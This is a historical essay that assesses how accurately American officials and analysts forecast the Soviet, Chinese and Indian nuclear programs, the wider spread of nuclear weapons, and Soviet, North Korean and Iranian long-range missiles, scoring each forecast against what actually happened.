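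The office also paid little attention to the subject. None of the about 80 estimates it produced between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with the Soviet bomb. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections, and the United States had no agents on Soviet soil. A month after the test, Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, complained bitterly in a memorandum that the other agencies would not let the CIA coordinate their work, and that the CIA's own collectors kept useful material from the analysts.

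Machle's complaint doesn't explain why the analysts rejected the calcium report, because they had it in hand. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the evidence at the time, attributed the rejection to hubris. Steury suggests that former physicists were more comfortable with a geological survey than with an informant's story, which seems at least as likely. But the organization was certainly in poor shape. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the test, the CIA issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although nearly all the experts examining the fallout were already convinced that the Soviets had tested one.

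### Did the scientists know better?

The scientists' forecasts from 1945 and 1946 were much more accurate than those of Groves or the CIA. Many of the scientists had worked with Soviet physicists in Western Europe before the war and knew how capable their Soviet colleagues were. About 300 scientists at Los Alamos also warned in September 1945 against taking the American program as a guide. They argued that the Soviets now knew a bomb was possible and could skip much of the laboratory work.

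Gordin thinks the physicists who predicted a short monopoly were right partly for the wrong reasons. They thought physics was the main difficulty, but it turned out to be the easy part. Uranium and industry delayed the Soviets most, as Groves had predicted. The physicists did not know how much uranium Groves had bought, so they could not make the CIA's mistake of relying on that information. In general, the people with the most access to secrets expected the monopoly to last longest. Many of the scientists who warned of a short monopoly were also campaigning for international control of atomic energy, and predicting an early Soviet bomb helped their case.

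The scientists who made forecasts in 1948 did no better than the CIA. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, told a reporter in May that the Soviets would need at least four years, and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Even four years was about three times as long as they actually took. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote in an April 1948 letter that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Confronted with the letter in 1954, he admitted it had been a bad guess.

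The date of a forecast mattered about as much as the forecaster's profession. "Five years" was a decent estimate in 1945, but Gordin shows that people were still giving it in 1947 and 1949, counting from whenever they spoke. Few of them said whether they meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile, so they could repeat the number without noticing that its meaning had changed. A forecaster who predicted 1950 at the end of the war and never revised the date would have been more accurate than nearly everyone else.

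### What the spies and the Germans were worth

Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that espionage saved the Soviets "a year or two". On that estimate, they would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's July 1948 forecast would then have a ratio of 1.6 to 2.3, and spying would account for between a quarter and a half of its error. The Franck committee's forecast of three or four years would be less accurate, too short by at least a year, with a ratio of 0.5 to 0.8. The committee had forecast an independent Soviet effort, but the Soviets used stolen information to match its date and beat the CIA's.

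Other historians put less weight on the spies. Houghton accepts that the Soviets learned a great deal from them, but says that stolen information could not replace qualified scientists or make up for weak industry. Gordin doesn't estimate how much time spying saved, though his account of what delayed the Soviets suggests a limit, since a country still waiting for plutonium gains little from having a bomb design early. But spies could also report on reactors and chemical plants, where a warning about a dead end might save months. A saving of one year seems easier to defend than two. We can't know how long the program would have taken without Fuchs.

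The Smyth Report, the official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, probably mattered less than its critics thought. The government published it in August 1945. Groves wanted it out because it would set the limit of what anyone who had worked on the bomb could legally discuss. Conant said that anyone could collect the same information in under three months for very little money. If he was right, the report saved the Soviets three months at most. Nearly every newspaper article on the Soviet test still mentioned it. Steury includes it among the advantages that the CIA overlooked, while Houghton stresses that it contained no diagrams and nothing about manufacturing.

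The value of the German scientists is harder to judge. They could not have taught the Soviets to build a bomb. Their own program was far behind, as American intelligence had found by late 1944, and Houghton notes that the Americans and British took its best scientists anyway. Steury believes that German expertise gave the Soviet program a jump start, but supports this by saying, incorrectly, that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was close to having a bomb by the time the Americans captured him.

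They did know how to make uranium metal. Nikolaus Riehl had worked for the company that produced it in wartime Germany, and by 1946 he and his team were refining uranium on an industrial scale at Elektrostal, near Moscow. His plant received calcium from Bitterfeld. Most of the ore also came from conquered territory. Arneson's note put Soviet uranium production in 1949 at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons, more than four-fifths, came from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. These are American estimates and may have missed some Soviet mines, but if ore was the main bottleneck, the mines of central Europe could have saved the Soviets as much time as the spies did. The CIA knew about the mines, the calcium and Riehl, so this was the kind of help it could most easily include in its forecast.

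### What the United States did with four years

The clearest American success was detecting that the monopoly had ended. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect foreign atomic tests. Its scientists had studied how to catch radioactive dust from an explosion. By the spring of 1949 a provisional network was running, with filters on weather aircraft that flew regularly over the North Pacific.

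On September 3, 1949, one of these aircraft picked up radioactivity on its filters while flying from Japan to Alaska. The network's 111 earlier alarms had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. More flights then collected fresh debris, the Navy found it in rainwater, and British aircraft detected it north of Scotland. Chemists identified a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to within a few days. The secretary of defense still suspected a reactor accident, but a panel of experts under Bush confirmed that it was a bomb. Truman announced the news on September 23, though the Soviets had hoped to keep the test secret. The network had been in routine operation for only a few months, and it might not have been ready if the air force had planned around mid-1953, or even mid-1950.

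International control was the most ambitious proposed use of the monopoly. Bush and Conant had suggested in 1944 that all countries should share their atomic research under an international body with the right to inspect any laboratory or factory. Stimson made a similar case in 1945 in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*. He wrote that whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered less than whether they were willing partners when they succeeded. His range came from the scientists, industrialists and officers who had built the American bomb. Another official cautiously concluded, in a policy memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, that the monopoly would last at most twenty years. That limit was correct but too distant to give officials a reason to hurry.

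Groves's long forecast supported the opposite policy. He thought the bomb would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage, and James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, wanted to use it to make the Soviets more manageable. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it wanted the bombs destroyed first. A shorter forecast might have made American officials more willing to compromise, but an agreement would still have been doubtful because Stalin had already ordered his own bomb.

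Almost nobody tried to make American cities less vulnerable. The Franck committee had suggested scattering industry and population so that no small area would be worth attacking, and wanted this studied at once because the country might have only three or four years to start with. The United States never began dispersal. *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, a newspaper report from the time, gives Szilard's estimate that it would cost $20 billion a year for ten years. He thought the Soviets could do the same in two or three years. He also forecast that the first Soviet bomb would go off in six years, when the Americans would have been little more than halfway through.

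Ordinary defenses were not much more advanced. In 1949 the Air Force was still assembling a stopgap radar screen from wartime equipment, and the country had no federal civil defense agency until after the Korean War began. A few weeks after the test, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet Tu-4 bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States and return home, and could hit targets farther east on one-way flights.

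The U.S. government put money into making more bombs. Time's *The Atomic Age Sanctity Security* reported that Groves wanted to continue production, at $500 million a year, until the world had agreed on a workable policy. In November 1945, Bush and Groves assumed in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that the country would at least keep making the explosive material. The stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to more than a hundred by the end of 1949. That year, according to Arneson, American engineers were also starting to leave uranium in their reactors longer, which would roughly double the plutonium it yielded.

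The Soviets were much slower to build an arsenal than to test a bomb. Burr notes that they had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. The Air Force had badly overrated the Soviets. The CIA had forecast the first bomb for mid-1953, which would have been a fair forecast of a Soviet stockpile. The United States therefore had some years after the test to prepare, and it did so more urgently than in the four years before. In April 1950 an interagency report, NSC 68, called for a huge increase in military spending, and Truman had by then decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

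The test had political effects before the Soviet Union had a stockpile of bombs. Burr cites the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov's view that the bomb made Stalin more confident when he approved North Korea's plan for its June 1950 invasion of the South.

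## The hydrogen bomb and later nuclear weapon states

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, on November 1, 1952. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb also fuses light ones and can be made almost as powerful as its designers like. On August 8, 1953, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov announced that the American monopoly was over, and four days later the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. The American lead had lasted nine months, or three years if the August device doesn't count as a hydrogen bomb. Meanwhile, American forecasters had begun to ask how many other countries would build atomic bombs.

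### The Soviet tests of 1953 and 1955

In June 1953 the CIA (1953) and the other American intelligence agencies estimated what the Soviet Union could do by 1957. They had no evidence that it was developing thermonuclear weapons, but they knew what Klaus Fuchs could have told it, because he had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946. They thought that with this information the Soviets might test fusion reactions by mid-1953 but were very unlikely to test a full-scale device before mid-1954. They added that the Soviets might also test something based on their own, different approach by mid-1954.

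The Soviet test came two months later. The Wilson Center describes American shock at the timing and quotes the CIA's historians, who called it "a scant nine months" after Mike. But the estimate was better than this reaction suggests, because the Soviets had tested fusion reactions at about the time analysts thought they might. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) concluded that the Soviets had used fusion to get more energy out of uranium and plutonium, and that fusion itself had supplied little of the explosion's energy. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a note on Soviet tests of the 1950s, also supports the finding of Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, that the August device was not a "superbomb" and had a much lower yield.

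The Soviet Union tested a bomb comparable to Mike in November 1955. Analysts later identified the blast as the first Soviet test of a two-stage device, the type the Americans had built. The National Security Archive has published an eyewitness's account of the explosion.

The agencies approved their estimate on June 9, 1953, a little over a year before mid-1954. The error ratio is about 6 if the August 1953 device counts as a hydrogen bomb and about 0.4 if only the 1955 bomb does. The later test is the better choice because only that bomb was comparable to Mike. Its date was consistent with the estimate, which gave mid-1954 only as the earliest likely date for a full-scale test.

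It is harder to say whether the Soviets had help with the 1955 bomb, though Fuchs probably gave them little. In May 1952 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at wartime Los Alamos, wrote a secret history of the American program. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews 1990) used this history after the government released most of it. Calculations in 1950 had shown that the design Fuchs knew would not work, and Bethe wrote that this design must have led the Soviets to "the same failure". He argued that the successful American design had come from "a series of accidents", so a similar Soviet course would be "a most remarkable coincidence". Bethe gave no date, so his forecast has no ratio, but the Soviets tested such a bomb three and a half years after he wrote.

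Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviets learned the secret from Mike's fallout, which carried traces of how the bomb had worked. Bethe told them in 1987 that the debris could "definitely" have helped, and that the Soviets would have needed about three years to make use of it. He also said that British scientists had found the key to their own hydrogen bomb in debris that the United States had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. If the Soviets did the same with Mike, the American test helped them copy the bomb.

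Bethe admitted that this was unproven. The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reported that histories of the American hydrogen bomb project had documented no major spying, and that nobody knew exactly how the Soviet physicists had come up with the idea. A simpler explanation may be that other able physicists could have reached the same idea with less luck than Bethe knew the Americans had needed.

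Vannevar Bush had foreseen the problem with fallout and urged the secretary of state to postpone the Mike test. He wanted to offer the Soviets an agreement that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb. Each side could detect the other's tests, so the agreement would have needed no inspectors. The United States tested Mike on schedule, three days before a presidential election, and gave up the chance to make that offer while neither side had the weapon.

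### China tests early, with the wrong fuel

China's nuclear program began with Soviet help. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) describes Soviet work on uranium prospecting, a research reactor and a large plant for separating uranium-235, the form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. A quarrel between the two governments disrupted this help in 1959, and China then continued largely on its own.

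American forecasts for China were first too early and then too late. In February 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent President Kennedy a table of possible nuclear states, reproduced in Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). McNamara expected China's first test within a year, but it took twenty months, until October 1964. In August 1964 satellites and other sources showed that a probable test site near Lop Nor was almost ready, but the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) concluded that, on balance, a test would probably not come before the end of the year.

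China tested its bomb on October 16, fifty-one days after the August estimate. The analysts had expected a wait of at least 127 days, about 2.5 times as long, though the miss was only eleven weeks. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (1964), a memorandum written shortly before the explosion, mentions that the agencies planned to update the estimate the following week.

American analysts were also wrong about the fuel. According to the National Security Archive, Washington expected a plutonium bomb because earlier nuclear powers had all begun with plutonium, and officials were startled when air force data showed highly enriched uranium. Analysts later thought the uranium had come from a plant at Lanzhou, according to an estimate in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's documentary series. The mistake about fuel may well explain why they got the date wrong,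 because analysts who expect plutonium will look for reactors and treat a finished test site as premature. They had made a similar error in 1949, when they looked for heavy water while the Soviets were using graphite.

Yusuf writes that American intelligence "completely missed" China's nuclear progress. That seems too harsh for the 1960s, when the agencies knew about the program and misjudged its timing by only months.

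### India and the ten-year wait

American analysts believed for a decade that India was a few years from a bomb. In 1963 both McNamara's table and an intelligence estimate put India four or five years from a bomb. In October 1964, days after the Chinese test, analysts estimated a better than even chance that India would decide to build weapons within a few years, and judged that it could have about a dozen by 1970. India exploded its first device in May 1974, more than eleven years after McNamara's forecast, and had no deliverable arsenal until about 1990.

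Most of these were forecasts of what India could do. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* quotes several that counted from an Indian decision to go ahead. The State Department's intelligence bureau estimated one to three years in 1964, and the intelligence agencies jointly estimated less than a year in 1966. In August 1972 they gave a range of "a few days to a year". India took about two years from 1972, when work resumed. That falls within the State Department's range and is about twice the 1966 estimate, a forecast-to-actual ratio of about 0.5. Lavoy, however, thinks a covert program had been running for more than a decade by 1966, which would make all the estimates far too short.

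The 1972 estimate also made the best prediction in the series. It gave roughly even odds that India would test a device in the next several years and call it peaceful. American attention then shifted elsewhere, and when India did this in 1974, there was no warning. A later internal review found that India had been too low a priority, and that each group collecting intelligence had assumed another was responsible for finding out India's intentions.

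Analysts also relied too much on two assumptions. The first was that India's decision would depend on China's behavior, so with no sign of a Chinese attack they saw little reason for India to build a bomb. The second was that India would keep its promises about foreign equipment. India took the plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and had said openly that it did not think a peaceful underground explosion would break the supply agreement. British intelligence had noted that India might evade the controls on Canadian reactors, but cut this judgment before sharing its assessment with allies.

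### Kennedy's fifteen to twenty-five

In March 1963 Kennedy warned the public that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In the mid-1970s six states had them, or seven counting India. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them.

Kennedy based his warning on McNamara's study, which forecast eight new nuclear states by 1973 and more soon afterwards as the cost fell. But McNamara was more careful in his table than Kennedy was in the speech, listing how soon each country could test a bomb and, in a separate column, how much it wanted one.

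| Country | Estimated years to first test, from February 1963 | Motivation, according to McNamara | Outcome | Error ratio if read as a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested October 1964 | 0.6 or less |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No test | Below 0.04 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Has weapons, no acknowledged test | Cannot be scored |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No test | Below 0.05 |
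| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested May 1974 | About 0.4 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No test | Below 0.08 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No test | Below 0.1 |

The last column counts every country that could build a weapon and ignores the motivation column. That is unfair to McNamara, who plainly didn't expect Canada to build a bomb by 1965. The intelligence agencies' estimate of June 1963 was also more restrained than Kennedy's. They judged that eight countries besides France had the resources to develop nuclear forces within a decade, but that probably only China had started a weapons program.

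### How well did the forecasters do?

Yusuf and Lavoy both compared the forecasts with later events, but neither scored them numerically. Yusuf surveyed declassified American estimates and a large body of expert writing from 1945 to 2007, and found the independent experts more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Lavoy used a much smaller set, McNamara's memorandum and three intelligence documents from 1963, 1966 and 1985, and judged the forecasts more favorably. The 1966 estimate named India as the only country likely to start a weapons program in the next several years. It also named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the most likely to want one within a decade, but predicted that all three would need "substantial outside help". Lavoy concludes that it underestimated South Africa's ability to build weapons on its own. The government had removed the paragraphs on India before release,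 so Lavoy could not check the most important part.

Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) gives American assessments a score of nearly 80 percent, while Yusuf found that most experts expected the bomb to spread faster than it did. These findings are compatible because Miller scored judgments about particular countries' intentions, while Yusuf looked largely at forecasts of how far and how fast the bomb would spread. Most countries in most years had no plan to build a bomb, so an analyst who always said so would also have scored well. The improvement between the late 1950s and the 1960s, which Miller attributes to the agencies learning from early failures, is therefore more impressive than the 80 percent.

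*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s with what historians now know. A minority of the assessments were clear overestimates, and these were more common where analysts believed that rivals were in an arms race. More information helped analysts describe a country's facilities but did not reliably help them judge how the country intended to use them. Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, and historians still disagree about Argentina's intentions.

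The Argentine case shows that a correct forecast can rest on incomplete evidence. Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant in 1978, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British analysts found no evidence of a weapons program in 1979 and were probably right, but they didn't know about the plant. In 1974 West German intelligence had ranked Argentina with Israel and South Africa as a country that could build a bomb fairly quickly. Its analysts knew the technology well because West German companies had supplied much of Argentina's equipment. They were still wrong to group Argentina with those countries, since it never built a weapon and probably never meant to.

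In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoided vague wording by asking for probabilities. They asked thirteen people in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries was to test a bomb and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last deadline passed in 2022. They scored each answer by squaring the gap between the probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

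Proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists clearly did better than a simple prediction that nothing would change. Both groups overestimated the risk, though the specialists did so less, and forecasts became less accurate as the time horizon grew. The same study found no advantage for specialists in predicting changes to national borders, so expertise in world politics doesn't always help. But only fifteen of the respondents were proliferation specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so a few good guesses about those three countries could account for much of the specialists' lead.

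*The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) compares what American experts and officials have written about nuclear history since the 1960s with the historical record, and offers a reason for the persistent overestimates. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had applied the word "proliferation" to nuclear weapons in 1961. In biology the word describes cells that multiply by dividing, and Pelopidas argues that it led people to expect the number of nuclear states to rise by itself. They then remembered the countries that unexpectedly built a bomb and forgot the larger number that unexpectedly did not.

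The argument about memory is persuasive, but the word probably did less harm. McNamara's table had a column for motivation two years after Wohlstetter introduced the word. A forecaster can also overcount by listing the countries with reactors.

### Why the count was too high and the clock too slow

As nuclear technology spread in the 1960s, more countries became able to build a bomb, but most of them never decided to. Some had American or Soviet protection, and others thought the weapon would cost more than it was worth. In 1985 American intelligence concluded that developing countries' reasons for wanting the bomb had been weaker than analysts once thought, and that the costs of getting it had risen. Forecasts based on what countries could do therefore overestimated the number of nuclear states.

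A state that has decided to build nuclear weapons will make sacrifices that an ordinary government would refuse, get help wherever it can, and hide its progress. It may also choose a route that nobody is watching, as the Soviet Union did with graphite and China did with uranium. Forecasts tend to overestimate how long such a state will take because analysts have to guess whether and when it decided to build a weapon, as well as how fast the work will go.

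Suppose a country needs four years to build a bomb, and analysts think it is equally likely to start today or never. They would do better to report the four years and the even odds separately than to combine them into a single forecast such as ten years. That forecast would be wrong in either case, because the country will have a bomb in four years or not at all.

Forecasts that were too slow also look more common than they were, because a forecast can be scored only if the country finishes a bomb. Egypt wanted nuclear weapons in the 1960s but gave up, so no ratio can be calculated for a forecast that it would take more than ten years. India's scientists, by contrast, needed longer than most analysts expected, even counting from the decision to resume work in 1972.

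### A design is not a bomb

Secrecy about bomb design explains little of the delay in the spread of nuclear weapons. In Livermore's Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, three physicists needed only about three years to produce a workable design without secret data, and a government could have used a larger team. Yet dozens of technically advanced countries have gone without nuclear weapons for decades.

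Governments can control plutonium and enriched uranium more easily than knowledge. A reactor or an enrichment plant takes years to build, needs unusual equipment, and can be inspected. China's quick success supports this, since Soviet engineers had helped with a uranium plant before they left. India had the materials well before its first test in 1974, so in its case the decision to build a bomb mattered most. Keeping designs secret still makes sense, because it makes rivals more likely to make mistakes and more dependent on testing, but it cannot replace controlling materials.

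### Iran's "time to a bomb"

Officials and analysts have for years quoted a "time to a bomb" for Iran, often called breakout time. This usually means how long Iran would take to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon once it decided to. Making a usable weapon from that uranium would take longer, so estimates with different end points can differ widely.

Like other "could" forecasts, such an estimate describes current capability and gives no calendar date, so analysts might say "three months" every year for ten years and be right each time. It depends on how much uranium Iran has already enriched and what machines it has to enrich more. The estimated time gets longer when an agreement limits enrichment or an attack destroys equipment, and shorter when Iran rebuilds.

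Iran is still not among the nine nuclear states in late 2026. This makes an old estimate a false alarm only if the forecaster also said that Iran would build a weapon, though critics sometimes treat the old estimates as a series of false alarms.

Tetlock and colleagues' forecasts for Iran can be scored because each had a deadline. All the deadlines have passed without an Iranian test, so anyone who gave Iran a high probability lost points. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead over the other forecasters grew, which suggests that the specialists had rated Iran the greater risk. The researchers and their colleagues also considered twelve ways nuclear history since 1997 might have gone differently, and judged only one, an Iranian bomb, to be moderately plausible. The specialists may have judged the danger correctly and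 still lost points because the bomb was never built.

### What governments did with the delay

The forecasts of the early 1960s may have turned out too high partly because they prompted governments to act. Kennedy's officials pursued a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, partly because it would make a first bomb more expensive and less respectable. They also proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force to reduce West Germany's interest in its own weapons, but the force was never created. They considered attacking China's nuclear plants, either alone, with the Soviets, or through the Chinese nationalists in Taiwan. The Soviets refused to join, and the United States chose diplomacy.

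Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in late 1963 that American interest in a formal nonproliferation agreement was 95 percent "because of Communist China", according to the National Security Archive. Countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Signatories without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspections of their nuclear materials, while keeping access to civilian nuclear technology.

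The inspections gave governments information as well as reassurance. British analysts used inspectors' reports to track individual Indian facilities after 1974, and international inspectors were the first foreign visitors to Argentina's enrichment plant after its existence became public. A country's refusal to sign the treaty was also informative but could mislead, since India and Argentina both stayed outside it for decades and only India built a bomb.

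India's test exposed a weakness in export controls. India had used American heavy water as well as the Canadian reactor, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The State Department denied that American heavy water had been used until Congress discovered that it had, and Congress passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act in 1978 over the department's objections. The United States also pressed other suppliers to hold back sensitive equipment. Under American pressure, West Germany gave up a plan to build a heavy-water plant in Argentina, though American officials sometimes also had commercial motives.

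The warning time was useful only when governments were willing to act on it. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, reports on a two-year project in which historians and more than fifty officials and analysts examined eight cases. When evidence of a South Korean weapons effort appeared in the late 1970s, the White House wanted to avoid another embarrassment like India and quickly pressed Seoul to stop. It also acted early on Taiwan, with good results. American officials also understood Pakistan's progress well and had considerable evidence about Israel's, but they put other interests first. Once those programs were fully underway, officials believed they no longer had a good way to stop them.

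## Long-range missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a nuclear warhead through space to a target more than 5,500 kilometers away. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy hundreds of ICBMs within a few years. In the 1990s, American analysts argued over how soon North Korea, Iran or Iraq could build even one. In both cases, the forecasts that caused the most alarm were far too early.

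### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an ICBM, and that autumn it launched the first two Sputnik satellites. The United States had no ICBM in service until the Atlas D in September 1959, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviets therefore had nothing to copy, and American analysts were trying to forecast how fast a rival would deploy a missile it had flown first.

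The CIA (1975) traces the missile gap controversy to an estimate written soon after the Sputniks. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the whole series of estimates in a 1968 paper, which is filed in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In December 1957 analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had lowered this to between 140 and 200 launchers in mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and later decided that even this was somewhat high.

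The February 1960 forecast was therefore about 6 to 20 times too high, even though it looked only a year and a half ahead. Its error ratio would be below 1 because the Soviets took longer than forecast to reach 140 launchers.

The analysts knew the missile itself well. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, explained in a draft briefing from February 1961 that they had monitored Soviet test firings and had photographs of the test range. The evidence on production and deployment, however, was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

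Since nobody could search most of Soviet territory, analysts reasoned that finding no launch sites did not prove there were none. That was sensible, but they then had to base their estimates on what Soviet factories could make and what they thought Soviet leaders ought to want, and they expected a large, steady buildup. They later concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles while developing a better one. There had been little sign of this decision in the test flights.

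The armed services also had a stake in the forecasts. Air Force intelligence often dissented with higher estimates, and Army intelligence with lower ones. Gresham, in a popular history, recounts that the head of Strategic Air Command, which would operate the American missiles, pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, ten times as many as the country eventually built. But service interests can't explain the whole error. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the text of the 1960 forecast, records that the Air Force was near the top of the agencies' common range and that every agency thought more than 200 launchers unlikely. The CIA had also consulted forty outside advisers. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence but came closer on ICBMs, probably because they made different assumptions about what the Soviets would do.

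Satellite photographs eventually helped settle the matter. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960, but Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only from a mission in late 1961. Until then, nobody could rule out missiles hidden in unexplored parts of Siberia.

The supposed missile gap came from comparing the missiles the Soviets might build with those the United States had or planned. The United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union. Soviet secrecy hid how small the Soviet force was, and may have seriously hurt the Soviets, since McNamara wanted to size the new American missile force to match theirs.

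### Fifteen years or five

By the 1990s the countries with ICBMs were trying to keep the technology from everyone else. Since 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier governments, has restricted exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and of their engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles. The regime had 28 members by 1995.

In November 1995, American intelligence agencies forecast that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous American states in the next fifteen years. The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) did not extend this forecast to Alaska and Hawaii. North Korea was developing the Taepo Dong 2, with an estimated range of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometers. At the longer range, it could hit parts of Alaska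 and the far western Hawaiian islands, which are more than 1,000 kilometers from Honolulu.

The analysts also described a fast case in which North Korea would have an ICBM with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometers by 2010. This would require a more aggressive program than they thought likely and faster progress than they thought possible. They ruled out an Iranian ICBM in less than fifteen years.

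GAO (1996), the auditing office of Congress, objected that the analysts had stated their main conclusion with complete certainty while admitting gaps in their intelligence, left critical assumptions unstated, and given no level of confidence for most of their other judgments. A panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also reviewed the estimate and found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process," as quoted by PBS. Republicans in Congress, who according to Thielmann wanted a different answer, set up a second commission and chose six of its nine members.

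In July 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission, formally the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, estimated that North Korea and Iran could each build a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. It disagreed with the 1995 analysts mainly about outside help. They had called foreign assistance a "wild card" that could suddenly speed up a program. The commissioners answered, "Foreign assistance is not a wild card. It is a fact." They also argued that the new missile states could move faster than the Americans and Soviets had, because they would accept less accurate and less reliable weapons and would need only a few of them. The commissioners warned that Washington might miss the signs, citing their judgment that North Korea had deployed an earlier missile, the No Dong, long before the US government recognized it.

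In one passage, the commissioners estimated that a country would need five years to be able to "inflict major destruction". In another, they gave the same estimate for a first flight, which can come years before a country has that ability.

### How the forecasts turned out

On August 31, 1998, six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage Taepo Dong 1 to try to put a satellite into orbit. Spadilliero (2026) compares this launch with the 1995 estimate and treats it as proof that the United States was unprepared. That is only partly fair, because the 1995 analysts had described the Taepo Dong 1 by name as a two-stage missile with a range of up to 3,000 kilometers, and some of them thought North Korea could test it at any time. They did not foresee the third stage, which failed to put the satellite into orbit. The launch supported the commissioners' warning about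 surprises but provided little evidence about their five-year estimate.

In a new forecast in 1999, the agencies projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face ICBMs from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq, according to the text of *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* on Iran Watch. North Korea flight-tested ICBMs in 2017. Iran has launched satellites, but neither Iran nor Iraq has a known ICBM.

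| Forecast | Time allowed | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, North Korea | More than 15 years | Flight tests in 2017 | Correct; 0.7 if read as "in 15 years" |
| 1995, Iran | At least 15 years | None by December 2026 | Correct |
| Commission, North Korea | 5 years from July 1998 | Flight tests in 2017 | About 0.26 |
| Commission, Iran | 5 years from July 1998 | None by December 2026 | Below 0.18 |
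| 1999, North Korea "most likely" | By 2015 | Flight tests in 2017 | About 0.9 |
| 1999, Iran "probably" | By 2015 | None by December 2026 | Below 0.6 |

The commission's ratios are based on the assumption that both countries had already decided by July 1998. Commissioner Richard Garwin rejected that reading. In an article published by the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that the commission had never predicted that a threat would actually emerge within five years, and that its differences with the 1995 estimate were "more apparent than real". This is literally correct, but it doesn't help a government decide when to start building a defense.

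The 1995 forecast also looks more accurate because its wording covered only the 48 contiguous states, leaving out Alaska and Hawaii, which the president must also defend. But the analysts' view of the threat to those two states was too alarming. Some thought the Taepo Dong 2 could be operational by 2000, and North Korea had still not flown it by the summer of 2003.

The 1995 estimate was more useful than the commission's forecast for deciding when to build defenses. North Korea did not test an ICBM for more than two decades, so a government that believed the estimate could have spent the first fifteen years on research and testing. The commission was more useful to the people collecting intelligence, because it rightly told them to look for purchased technology and to expect missiles that flew with little warning. The 1999 estimate included some of that advice and came closest to the date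 of the North Korean tests, though it was wrong about Iran.

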